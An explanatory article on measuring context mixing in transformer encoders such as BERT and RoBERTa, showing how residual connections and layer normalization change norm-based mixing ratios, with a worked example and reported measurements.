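# Residual connections and layer normalization in measures of how much transformer tokens mix context

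## What an encoder layer does to a token

A transformer is a neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The network is a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token from that token's previous vector and those of the other tokens. Context mixing means that information from other tokens enters a token's vector. Near the top of the stack, the vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers can therefore differ considerably from the vector for "bank" in a sentence about loans, although both began as the same vocabulary entry.

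Understanding how a transformer uses context requires measuring how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens and how much from the token itself. Early studies estimated this from attention weights, which set each token's share when the layer combines their vectors. But a layer also contains other operations, some of which carry the token's own vector forward or rescale the result. Most of the measurements concern BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once and produces a vector for every token in it.

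### Tokens and training

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built BERT in two sizes. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers. It splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 and represents each token with 768 numbers. The vector that enters the first layer is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token's identity, its position, and the text segment it belongs to. An input can hold two segments, such as a question and a passage. BERT needs the position vector because attention alone ignores word order. Each token in BERT can draw on tokens to its left and right, whereas a token in a GPT model can draw only on what precedes it.

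Some tokens don't stand for words. BERT places [CLS] at the start of every input, and classifiers use the final vector at that position to label the whole text, for instance as a favourable or unfavourable film review. [SEP] marks the end of each segment. During training, [MASK] replaces words that the model has to predict.

This recovery task is masked-language-model training. The training program picks 15% of the token positions at random, and the model must predict the original token at each one from the final vector there. The program replaces the token with [MASK] in 80% of these cases, replaces it with a random token in 10%, and leaves it unchanged in 10%. In an example from Devlin and colleagues, if the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the model's input is usually "my dog is [MASK]", sometimes "my dog is apple", and sometimes the original sentence. They chose this mix because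 [MASK] never occurs when people later use the model on ordinary text. With this mix, the input also doesn't show which tokens the model will have to predict, so the model needs a usable vector for every token.

The input at a [MASK] position does not contain the missing word, so the model needs information from other tokens to predict it well. The training task therefore requires context mixing. BERT also learned to predict from the [CLS] vector whether the second segment followed the first in the source text, as it did in half of the training examples.

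### From token vectors to attention

Token i enters a layer as a vector x_i, a row of d = 768 numbers, and X denotes the whole sequence x_1, …, x_n. The layer begins with multi-head attention. BERT-base has 12 attention heads per layer, and each head uses its own learned matrices to turn every token vector into three vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query of token i and the key of token j determine how much the value of token j contributes to the head's output for token i.

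The head multiplies the query and the key number by number and adds up the products, which gives a score. It then divides the score by the square root of 64. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because they suspected that large scores would leave the next step with gradients too small for training. That next step is the softmax, which turns token i's scores s_i1, …, s_in into attention weights:

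α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in))

The weights are positive and sum to one. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Token i is itself among the candidates, so some of the weight can go to its own value vector.

Each head multiplies the value vectors by their weights and adds them up. The layer joins the 12 results end to end, which restores the full 768 numbers, and multiplies them by one more learned matrix, the output projection. Cutting this matrix into 12 slices, one per head, gives the same result in a more useful form, because the output of attention becomes a plain sum over heads and tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write it as

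ATTN(x_i, X) = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h f^h(x_j), where f^h(x) = (x W_V^h + b_V^h) W_O^h

Here h runs over the heads and j over the tokens. W_V^h and b_V^h are the matrix and the bias vector that produce the head's values, W_O^h is the head's slice of the output projection, and f^h(x_j) is the transformed value vector of token j, again 768 numbers long. (Implementations also add one fixed bias vector at the end. It is the same for every token and carries nothing from one to another, so analyses of mixing drop it.)

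### The rest of the layer

The residual connection now adds x_i, the vector that token i brought into the layer, to the output of attention. Nothing multiplies x_i on the way. The sum then goes through layer normalization, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, devised to speed up and steady the training of neural networks. For a vector y,

LN(y) = ((y − m(y)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ + β

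where m(y) is the mean of the numbers in y, s(y) is their standard deviation, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The vectors γ and β, which the model learns, stretch and shift each coordinate separately. With γ at one and β at zero, the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) becomes roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). So does (2, 6, 10, 14), because normalization removes the overall scale of its input.

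Put together, these operations form the attention block:

x̃_i = LN(ATTN(x_i, X) + x_i)

with x̃_i as the block's output for token i. This order, with normalization after the residual addition, is post-norm, and Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, note that both the original transformer and BERT follow it; pre-norm models such as GPT-2 normalize the vector before attention instead.

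A feed-forward network (FFN) then expands x̃_i from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each, and reduces the result to 768. A residual connection adds x̃_i to that result, and another layer normalization, with its own γ and β, completes the encoder layer. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, write these steps as LN(FFN(x̃_i) + x̃_i). The output is token i's input vector for the next layer.

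Only attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, and layer normalization computes its mean and standard deviation from a single token's vector. Both can still change how much information from other tokens contributes to that vector by enlarging some coordinates and shrinking others.

### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

Attention weights are easy to extract and plot, and for some years they were the standard evidence on what a transformer attends to. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) stated the usual interpretation, that a weight governs how "important" another token is for a token's next vector, but also reported results that cast doubt on it. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base, more than half of all attention went to [SEP]. If attention had been spread evenly over a 128-token segment,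 each of its two [SEP] tokens would have received about 1/128 of it.

Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply to the current token. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, and words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues also found that, from layer 5 upward, the model's training loss responds very little to changes in the attention weights on [SEP]. They doubted that [SEP] collects a summary of the segment for other tokens to read, because in the heads concerned it gave more than 90% of its own attention to itself and the other [SEP], and so gathered little to pass on.

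A large attention weight can have little effect because attention multiplies each weight α_ij by the transformed vector f(x_j) before summing. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 0.4, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 10 adds one of length 2, five times as long. Because transformed vectors differ in length, ranking tokens by weight alone can give the wrong order.

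Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the lengths of these transformed vectors in BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length averaged 22% of the mean. The figure was 12% for the vectors entering the heads, so most of the spread arises in the heads' own matrices. Heads that gave [SEP] more attention weight tended to give it shorter vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for other tokens. Common words had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency.

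The 2020 paper uses this to define the norm-based contribution, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, which replaces the weight α_ij with the length of the vector that a source token adds. For a whole layer, the measure sums a source token's vectors over all heads before taking the length, ‖Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)‖, because vectors from different heads can partly cancel. By this measure, [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation contribute little in BERT, regardless of their weights. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word with the German word of highest weight or highest norm and compared the pairs with a human alignment. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% with norms and 29.8% with weights.

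The mismatch also occurs in current language models, where many heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines sinks partly by the gap between their large weight and small contribution. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that sinks have unusually short value vectors. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to show that a head's output can be no longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths. If most of the weight falls on short vectors, attention adds little, and the residual connection passes the token on almost unchanged.

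A measure based on the separate lengths of vectors counts two long vectors as large even when they point in opposite directions and cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore multiply three factors: the attention weight, the length of the transformed vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. They tested the factors on four decoder models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by deleting the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest, leaving attention sinks in place. Raw attention weights were the worst at identifying important tokens. Adding length improved the ranking, and adding direction improved it further.

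Attention to a sink may still affect the prediction, because even a short value vector can matter if its direction offsets other vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vector points slightly against those of the other tokens, and when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank it towards zero, the model's predictions got steadily worse. A norm-based contribution is therefore best read as the size of what a token adds, which need not match its effect on the prediction.

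The 2020 measure has a more basic gap as a measure of context mixing. It compares only the vectors inside ATTN(x_i, X) and omits the x_i that the residual connection adds to the output. This connection adds x_i in full even when a head gives token i no weight on itself. Clark and colleagues' finding that most heads put little weight on the current token therefore does not by itself show that each layer largely replaces a token's vector with material from its neighbours. How far the block moves the token also depends on the length of the attention vector relative to x_i and on how layer normalization changes both.

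## Splitting a block's output among its input tokens

Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the norm-based measure to the whole attention block by writing the block's output at each token as a sum of vectors, one for each input token. The sum is exact apart from a few fixed bias vectors. They then calculated the mixing ratio by comparing the length of the token's own vector with the length of the sum of the other tokens' vectors.

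### Attention and the residual connection

Take one token, i, in one attention block. The terms in its attention output that come from the same source token j, one per head, add up to a single vector:

a_j = Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)

The length of a_j is the norm-based contribution from the 2020 paper. The residual connection then adds x_i. This vector comes from token i alone, so it belongs with a_i, the vector that token i adds to itself through attention. Leaving one bias aside for the moment, the vector y that enters layer normalization is

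y = Σ_j y_j, where y_i = a_i + x_i and y_j = a_j for every other token

In a text of 100 tokens, 99 of these vectors are the same as in the 2020 measure, and only the token's own vector is different.

The own part y_i combines x_i, which is copied unchanged, with a_i, which has passed through the heads' matrices. Both come from position i, so neither counts as context. But after the first layer, x_i already contains information from other tokens, added by earlier layers. The decomposition therefore measures what one block adds, and much of a token's content may still come from context even when its own part is large.

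### Layer normalization

Layer normalization is harder to split because it divides by the standard deviation s(y), and the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. Kobayashi and colleagues compute s(y) once, from the complete vector, and use that number for every part. The other steps split without difficulty. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so centring y gives the same result as centring each part and adding them up:

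y − m(y) = Σ_j (y_j − m(y_j))

Dividing each part by the same number, or multiplying each by γ coordinate by coordinate, also gives the same total as doing so after the addition. This yields a distributive law for layer normalization:

LN(y) = Σ_j g_y(y_j) + β, where g_y(y_j) = ((y_j − m(y_j)) / s(y)) ⊙ γ

The mean in g_y comes from the part, and the standard deviation comes from the whole.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write layer normalization in matrix form as LN(y) = L y / s(y) + β, where s(y) is the standard deviation of y and the matrix L subtracts the mean and then applies γ. With four coordinates, the centring step is a matrix with 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 everywhere else. L is the same for every input, so s(y) is the only part of layer normalization that depends non-linearly on y. Engineers can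 therefore merge centring, γ and β into the weights of neighbouring layers in advance, but the model has to compute the standard deviation afresh for each vector, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

### The biases

An attention block adds three kinds of fixed vector: the value bias in each head, the output bias b_O after the heads, and β at the end of layer normalization. None of them comes from a particular token, and researchers differ on how to account for them when splitting the output.

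Kobayashi and colleagues keep the value bias inside f^h(x_j) and drop b_O. The 2021 analysis also ignores β. Because the attention weights in a head sum to one, the value biases in that head always add up to the same vector, b_V^h W_O^h, however the head distributes its attention. The decomposition divides this constant among the source tokens in proportion to their weights, so a token with a large attention weight is credited with a large share of a vector the head would have added anyway.

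Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, avoid this by putting all biases, including the value biases, into a separate term. They split BERT's vectors by type of component instead of by token. The four terms are the original input, the output of all attention layers so far, the output of the feed-forward networks, and the biases together with the means that layer normalization subtracts. The bias term was the largest of the four at layer 11 and made up as much as 23% of the final vector. Because it includes biases accumulated through the whole network, this share does not measure how much a single block adds, but it shows that the token parts can fall well short of the full vector.

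Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, want the token parts to add up to the full vector, because they follow those parts all the way to the model's prediction. They therefore divide each bias b among the tokens. Applied to the attention vectors above, their rule gives token j the share

|b · a_j| / Σ_k |b · a_k|

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the products. A long vector that points along the bias gets a large share, and a vector at right angles to it gets none. Modarressi and colleagues chose the rule partly on the strength of preliminary results and accept that others are possible. Any such rule is a convention, since the model itself never assigns its biases to tokens.

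Leaving b_O and β out of the mixing ratio is simpler. Including them in either the context's part or the token's own part would make the ratio depend on vectors that are the same for every text.

### The mixing ratio

The mixing ratio compares two lengths, that of the summed context vectors and that of the token's own part:

r_i = ‖Σ_{j≠i} g_y(y_j)‖ / (‖Σ_{j≠i} g_y(y_j)‖ + ‖g_y(y_i)‖)

The ratio is 0% if the other tokens contribute nothing, 25% if the sum of their vectors is a third as long as the vector from the token itself, and 50% if the two are equally long. It approaches 100% when almost nothing of the token's own vector is left.

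The same formula works at earlier points in the block. Replacing g_y(y_j) with a_j gives the ratio for attention alone, and replacing it with y_j gives the ratio after the residual connection but before normalization. Comparing the three values shows how much each operation changes the result. An estimate from attention weights would be 1 − α_ii, a head's total weight on tokens other than i.

The ratio is not a percentage of the output, because the length of a sum of two vectors equals the sum of their lengths only if they point the same way. Context vectors often point partly against the token's own vector.

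### An example in four dimensions

Suppose a model uses vectors of four numbers and a token enters the block as x_i = (2, −2, 0, 0). Its attention to itself adds (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0). Two context tokens add (0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3). The learned γ is (1.5, 1, 1, 0.5), and all biases are zero.

The two context vectors add up to (0, 0.6, 0, −0.6), which has length √0.72, or about 0.849. The vector from the token's attention to itself has length 0.283, so the ratio for attention alone is 0.849 / (0.849 + 0.283) = 75%.

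The residual connection changes the token's own part to (2.2, −2.2, 0, 0), which has a length of 3.111, and leaves the context vectors unchanged. The ratio falls to 0.849 / (0.849 + 3.111) = 21.4%.

Layer normalization is applied to the complete vector y = (2.2, −1.6, 0, −0.6), which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(7.76 / 4), or about 1.393. Every part also has a mean of zero, so centring changes nothing here. Dividing by 1.393 and multiplying by γ gives the last row of the table.

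| Operations included | Token's own part | Summed context | Length of own part | Length of summed context | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0, −0.6) | 0.283 | 0.849 | 75.0% |
| Attention and residual connection | (2.2, −2.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0, −0.6) | 3.111 | 0.849 | 21.4% |
| Whole attention block | (2.37, −1.58, 0, 0) | (0, 0.43, 0, −0.22) | 2.848 | 0.482 | 14.5% |

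The two vectors in the last row add up to (2.37, −1.15, 0, −0.22), which is also the result of normalizing y directly.

The block changes this token's vector moderately, because x_i is more than twice as long as the summed context. Someone who looked only at attention would wrongly conclude that context dominates the new vector. The numbers here are invented, and the ratios in trained models have to be measured.

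### What normalization and the residual connection can change

The standard deviation has no effect on the mixing ratio because both lengths are divided by s(y), which cancels. If we multiply (2.2, −2.2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0, −0.6) by γ without dividing by 1.393, the ratio is still 14.5%. Layer normalization can change the ratio only through centring and γ.

In the example, γ lowers the ratio because it enlarges the first coordinate, where only the token's own part is nonzero, and halves the fourth, where only the summed context is. Reversing γ to (0.5, 1, 1, 1.5) would raise the ratio from 21.4% to 30.5%. Normalization can therefore favour either context or the token itself, depending on which coordinates hold the two parts and on the learned γ.

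Centring removes whatever a vector adds equally to all coordinates. If a context token added (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), its vector would be as long as each of the two context vectors in the example, but centring would reduce it to zero. A measure that stops before normalization would count this vector in full, although it has no effect on the block's output.

The residual connection can change less. It alters only the token's score for itself, so the other tokens' vectors keep their lengths and therefore their ranking. If the scores in the example are scaled to sum to one, including the residual connection lowers each context token's share from 40.5% to 13.9%, but the two shares remain equal. A study that ranks context tokens by their norm-based contributions within a layer would get the same order with or without the residual connection, but it would get the total amount of mixing wrong if it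 left the connection out.

Normalization can change how context tokens rank by the length of the vectors they add. Suppose that two tokens add (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.45, −0.45). The second vector is longer (0.64 versus 0.57), but multiplying both by the original γ makes the first longer (0.72 versus 0.50).

### The length of a sum and the sum of lengths

The mixing ratio adds the context vectors before taking the length of the sum, so they can cancel. In the example, the two context vectors are opposite in the first and third coordinates and equal in the other two. Each has a length of 0.6, but their sum has a length of 0.849. Adding the separate lengths would give a ratio before normalization of 1.2 / (1.2 + 3.111) = 27.8% instead of 21.4%.

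The gap grows with the number of tokens. If 100 context tokens each add a vector of length 1, all at right angles, their sum has a length of 10, while their separate lengths add up to 100. With an own part of length 10, the mixing ratio is 50%, but using the separate lengths would give 91%. A figure based on separate lengths can therefore rise as the text gets longer, even when the combined change to the token does not grow as fast.

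Adding the context vectors before taking their length is the right way to measure how far the context as a whole moves a token. If two context vectors cancel completely, they contribute nothing to the block's output, and the mixing ratio correctly leaves them out. Comparing individual tokens, as in a table of how much each token contributes to every other, requires taking the length of each vector separately. The context's total share in such a table will generally be higher than the mixing ratio, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

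Both figures at least use the real length of x_i. *GlobEnc*, by Modarressi and colleagues, includes for comparison a version that fixes the residual's share at half. It scales the lengths of the attention vectors to sum to one, halves them, and assigns the other half to the token itself. In the example, this would give context 40%, even if x_i were ten times as long.

### Length and direction

The mixing ratio also does not account for the angle between the context and the token's own part. In the example, the context adds 0.6 to a coordinate where the token's own part is −2.2, partly canceling it.

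Mickus and colleagues use a measure that takes this into account. They take the dot product of each part with the total and divide it by the squared length of the total. The resulting shares always sum to one, but a share can be negative. In the example before normalization, the token's own part has a share of 107.7% and the context has a share of −7.7%, although the mixing ratio for the same vectors is 21.4%.

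Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for doubting length. The output vectors of different tokens in a transformer tend to point in similar directions, while the parts that make them up spread out much more, especially in the first layers, so a part's direction relative to the output matters. A length also squares each coordinate, which lets a few outlier dimensions dominate the result. Their score measures how close a part comes to the block's output x̃_i:

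score of token j = max(0, ‖x̃_i‖₁ − ‖x̃_i − g_y(y_j)‖₁)

The subscript 1 means the length is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. The scores are then scaled to sum to one. In the example, both context tokens score zero and the token itself scores one, because neither context vector is closer to the output than a vector of zeros is. With this score, the residual connection can also change how the other tokens compare with one another, because it changes the output their vectors are compared with.

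These results are compatible because the signed share measures how much of the final vector a part accounts for, while length measures how large a change the part makes in any direction. A vector that points against a token's own vector still brings in information from elsewhere, so length fits the definition of context mixing better, although it can be misleading about which tokens support the result. For this reason, *Why bother with geometry?* (Mickus and Vázquez, 2023) reports both a length ratio and a cosine.

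### What "exact" means

The parts add up exactly to the vector that the model computed, but removing a token would not just subtract its part, because it would also change the standard deviation that layer normalization divides by. The split keeps this standard deviation at its value for the complete vector, which researchers describe as freezing it.

Suppose both context tokens in the example add nothing. The vector before normalization is then (2.2, −2.2, 0, 0), its standard deviation is 1.556 instead of 1.393, and the output changes from (2.37, −1.15, 0, −0.22) to (2.12, −1.41, 0, 0). The first coordinate falls by 0.25, even though the summed context was zero there. The context had partly opposed the token's own vector, which reduced the spread of the sum, so normalization scaled everything up slightly more. The decomposition counts that extra scaling as part of the token's own contribution.

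Removing the token's own part instead would have a much larger effect. Only the summed context would be left to normalize, and its length would rise from 0.48 to 1.58. More generally, Mickus and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their decomposition that its terms are not independent, because the scaling factors depend on the size of earlier vectors.

Baroni and colleagues measured the error from freezing the standard deviation in GPT-2 Small, a pre-norm model. They first used the frozen value to estimate how much each attention head adds directly to the model's score for the correct next token. They then subtracted each head's output from the vector that enters the final normalization, recomputed that normalization, and recorded the actual change in the score. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average gap between the estimated and actual effects was 49% of the average actual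 effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

To confirm the cause, they fine-tuned a version of the model in which a constant replaces the standard deviation in every normalization. The gap fell to zero in this version, compared with 58% in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalizations. The experiment concerns heads and prediction scores, so 49% is not an estimate of the error in a mixing ratio for BERT. But it does show that holding the standard deviation fixed in a trained model can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of a removal.

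The decomposition also treats the attention weights as fixed. Deleting a token from the text would make each head redistribute its weight among the remaining tokens, whose input vectors would also change in every layer above the first. *DecompX* describes a method that comes closer to deleting the token, Value Zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). It sets one token's value vectors in a layer to zero and scores the token by the cosine distance between the original and altered outputs. This score measures how much a vector changes under an intervention, while the mixing ratio describes the vector's composition. Normalization can respond to the change, but the attention weights stay the same.

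The parts can also sum correctly without being very informative about a model's behaviour. Mickus and Vázquez tested related decompositions on translation models, separating, for example, the contributions of the source sentence and the translation so far. Their measures correlated well with translation quality over a whole test set but were less suitable for individual sentences. They also trained three Russian-to-English models that differed only in their random starting point. The measures could vary more among these three than among models trained for different translation tasks. A figure from one trained model is therefore weak evidence about the architecture in general, and measuring several training runs is worth the extra computation.

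### The procedure

Kobayashi and colleagues have published their code for the 2020 and 2021 papers in a repository, *Implementations for 3 papers introducing to analyze Transformers using vector norms*. For a post-norm model such as BERT, the calculation for token i in one layer is as follows:

1. Run the model on a text. Record the vectors x_1, …, x_n that enter the layer, the attention weights of every head, and the attention block's real output x̃_i.
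2. For each source token j, compute f^h(x_j) in every head, including the value bias. Multiply it by α_ij^h and add up the results over the heads to get a_j.
3. Add x_i to a_i, and leave the other vectors unchanged. These are the parts y_j.
4. Add up all the parts and the output bias b_O to get the complete vector y. Compute s(y), including the small constant that implementations add to the variance to avoid division by zero.
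5. Subtract from each part its own mean, divide by s(y), and multiply by γ.
6. Treat b_O in the same way as a part in step 5. Add the result and β to the sum of the parts, and compare the total with x̃_i. Only rounding error should remain; Mickus and colleagues found agreement to within 10⁻⁷ when they checked their decomposition against BERT's real vectors. A larger gap points to a mistake such as a missing bias or a γ from the wrong normalization. The check covers only the total, so it would not reveal that x_i had gone to the wrong token.
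7. Add up the parts of all tokens except i, take the length of the sum, and divide it by itself plus the length of token i's own part. Repeat this for every token and average the ratios to get a figure for the layer.

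## Measured mixing ratios in BERT and RoBERTa, and why they are low

In September 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues published mixing ratios for 32 masked language models. The average for the attention blocks of BERT-base was 18.8%. At that ratio, the sum of the context vectors is a little under a quarter as long as the vector from the token itself. Calculating the ratio from attention weights alone would have given 97.1%.

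The 32 models were BERT in several sizes, 25 more copies of BERT-base that other researchers had trained with different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa. The paper mentions five sizes of BERT, but its tables list six. RoBERTa is based on BERT's design but was trained on more text and without the task of predicting whether one segment follows another. The main texts were the 992 Wikipedia passages from the 2020 paper, which each contain two consecutive paragraphs and average 122 tokens. As in BERT's training, [MASK] replaced about 12% of the tokens.

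Kobayashi and colleagues computed the mixing ratio for every token in every layer in five ways. Two use attention alone, measured by either attention weights or vector norms (lengths). Two add the residual connection, either as a fixed half of the output, which caps the ratio at 50%, or at its actual length. The fifth also includes layer normalization. The table gives the average ratios in percent.

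| Model | Layers | Weights | Norms | Weights, fixed half residual | Norms, real residual | Norms, whole attention block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 97.4 | 87.0 | 48.7 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 97.1 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 22.3 | 18.8 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 95.6 | 83.4 | 47.8 | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 96.2 | 85.3 | 48.1 | 29.6 | 27.2 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 95.5 | 85.7 | 47.8 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
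| BERT-tiny | 2 | 94.1 | 90.4 | 47.1 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 48.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 95.8 | 84.4 | 47.9 | 19.6 | 16.2 |

The residual connection causes most of the drop. For a token in BERT-base with exactly the average ratios, the sum of the context vectors within attention is nearly six times as long as the vector the token adds to itself. Once the residual connection adds x_i, the token's own part is 3.5 times as long as the context sum. The context sum doesn't change, so x_i must be between 3.3 and 3.7 times as long as it. Layer normalization then raises the ratio of the token's own part to the context from 3.5 to 4.3.

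Ratios for single tokens in single layers vary widely around the averages, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, 1.5% to 73.4% in RoBERTa-base, and 1.6% to 86.6% in BERT-large. A ratio above 50% means the context vector is longer than the token's own part, so some attention blocks do replace most of the input for some tokens.

### What a low ratio leaves open

In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) had already found evidence that residual connections were important, using a different method. They used gradients, which measure how much a small change in one part of a network changes its output, to find the path along which each input word most affected the prediction. Between one layer and the next, the path could go through an attention head or a residual connection. They tested grammar on a six-layer BERT with eight heads per layer, and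 sentiment on BERT-base. Across all tasks, the paths went through residual connections in 75.4% of these steps. A random choice among eight heads and one residual connection would pick the residual connection 11% of the time.

This percentage counts steps on a few influential paths and does not measure the length of vectors, so it is not another estimate of the mixing ratio. But it shows that BERT uses information carried by the residual connections for its predictions.

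The same experiments show why context can still matter when the ratio is low. In one test, BERT had to choose between "is" and "are" at a [MASK] position, depending on whether the subject was one farmer or several. Residual connections carried the subject's influence up through the layers at its own position. A single attention head in the last layer then transferred it to the [MASK] position, which was enough to affect the choice of verb.

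*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports that BERT chose the correct word form in 96% of a set of grammar tests, each of which depended on a cue word elsewhere in the sentence. Yet the scores for the attention block made it look as if BERT could not use those cues. A short context vector can still carry the information that decides a prediction.

### Model size, random seed and text

Small models have higher ratios than large ones, and depth seems to matter more than width. BERT-small and BERT-medium both represent a token with 512 numbers and have eight heads per layer. BERT-small has four layers and a ratio of 27.2%, while BERT-medium has eight layers and a ratio of 18.7%. BERT-mini has four layers and half as many numbers per token as BERT-small, but its ratio is almost the same at 26.4%.

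In a model with only two or four layers, each block may have to contribute more context. But the number of layers can't be the whole explanation, because BERT-base has about the same mixing ratio as BERT-medium despite having four more layers, and RoBERTa-large has a higher ratio than RoBERTa-base despite having twice as many.

The random seed makes little difference to the average mixing ratio. Across the 25 copies of BERT-base, the mean was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. The ratio is more stable across training runs than the translation measures of Mickus and Vázquez, which could vary considerably. The original BERT-base, at 18.8%, is about three standard deviations above the copies' mean, so the difference probably comes from something other than the seed.

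The choice of text matters just as little. Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the measurement for BERT-base on 872 film-review sentences, 1,000 examples from ten genres of English, and 1,000 news sentences. The average mixing ratios were 18.5%, 18.3% and 18.6%, although these texts are much shorter than the Wikipedia sequences.

The ratio based on attention weights is less stable, falling from 97.1% on Wikipedia to 91.7% on the news sentences, which average 21 tokens. Length alone could produce a shift of this size. If a token spread its attention evenly, it would give other tokens 99.2% of the weight in a 122-token text and 95.2% in a 21-token text. A weight-based ratio above 90% therefore partly reflects the number of other tokens.

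### Layers and special tokens

In BERT-base, early layers mix in more context than late ones, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between a layer's depth and its average mixing ratio. In RoBERTa-base the correlation is −0.98, so the ratio falls almost steadily from the first layer to the last. Kobayashi and colleagues compare this with earlier image-classification networks that had learned gates instead of fixed residual connections. Those gates also let more of the input through in later layers.

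[MASK] is an exception to the decline. In the middle and late layers of BERT-base, its mixing ratio is between 19% and 30%, while the average over all tokens is between 15% and 20%. [MASK] also has relatively high ratios in these layers for the other models and datasets. The contrast is clearer in measures that include the residual connection and normalization than in those based only on attention.

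The training task may explain why the mixing ratio is low in general but higher for [MASK]. Most tokens are visible and fit their context, so the correct output at their positions is the token itself, and the model can preserve its input. At a [MASK] position, the model has to predict the missing word from other tokens.

Training rewards more than copying, however, because some visible tokens are random replacements that the model has to correct. The model therefore needs some context at visible tokens too, to tell whether they belong there.

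The results for [CLS] are less consistent. In the four smallest BERT models and BERT-base, its mixing ratio peaks in the last layer or the one before. In BERT-large and both RoBERTa models, it peaks in the first layer. All the BERT models still mix a relatively large amount of context into [CLS] in their later layers. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to the task of predicting whether the second segment follows the first, which RoBERTa's training omits. The task may explain the late mixing in BERT, but it doesn't explain why the ratio in BERT-large peaks in the first layer.

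### Word frequency

Kobayashi and colleagues also ranked words by their frequency in BERT's training text, with "the" at rank 1, and computed the rank correlation between this rank and each token's mixing ratio. A negative correlation means that common words take in proportionally more context than rare words.

| Model | Norms with residual connection | Whole attention block |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | −0.83 | −0.71 |
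| BERT-base | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| BERT-base, mean of 25 seeds | −0.79 | −0.36 |
| BERT-medium | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| BERT-small | −0.22 | 0.19 |
| BERT-mini | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BERT-tiny | 0.26 | 0.24 |

For BERT-base, the correlation is weakly positive (0.16) with attention weights but negative for the whole block. The whole-block correlation is also negative on the other three datasets, between −0.40 and −0.42.

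It makes sense that rare words in BERT-base preserve more of their own vectors, because they often reveal much more about a text's subject than common words such as "the". Older methods for summarizing or comparing texts deliberately give common words less weight. Their 2020 paper had shown that rare words in BERT-base also add longer vectors to other tokens than common words do.

The finding does not hold for all model sizes. For the whole attention block, the correlation is close to zero in BERT-medium and positive in the three smallest models. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough capacity to learn the pattern. The table is consistent with this, since the correlation generally weakens as the models shrink, but the models differ in depth, width and number of heads at the same time. There is no result for RoBERTa because the researchers could not easily reconstruct its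 training text to count the words.

Even in BERT-base, the strength of the relationship depends on the measure. When the measure accounts for the residual connection but not layer normalization, the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.02 across the 25 seeds. Also accounting for layer normalization halves the average correlation and raises the standard deviation to 0.10. The correlation of −0.54 for the original BERT-base is therefore stronger than a typical training run would give.

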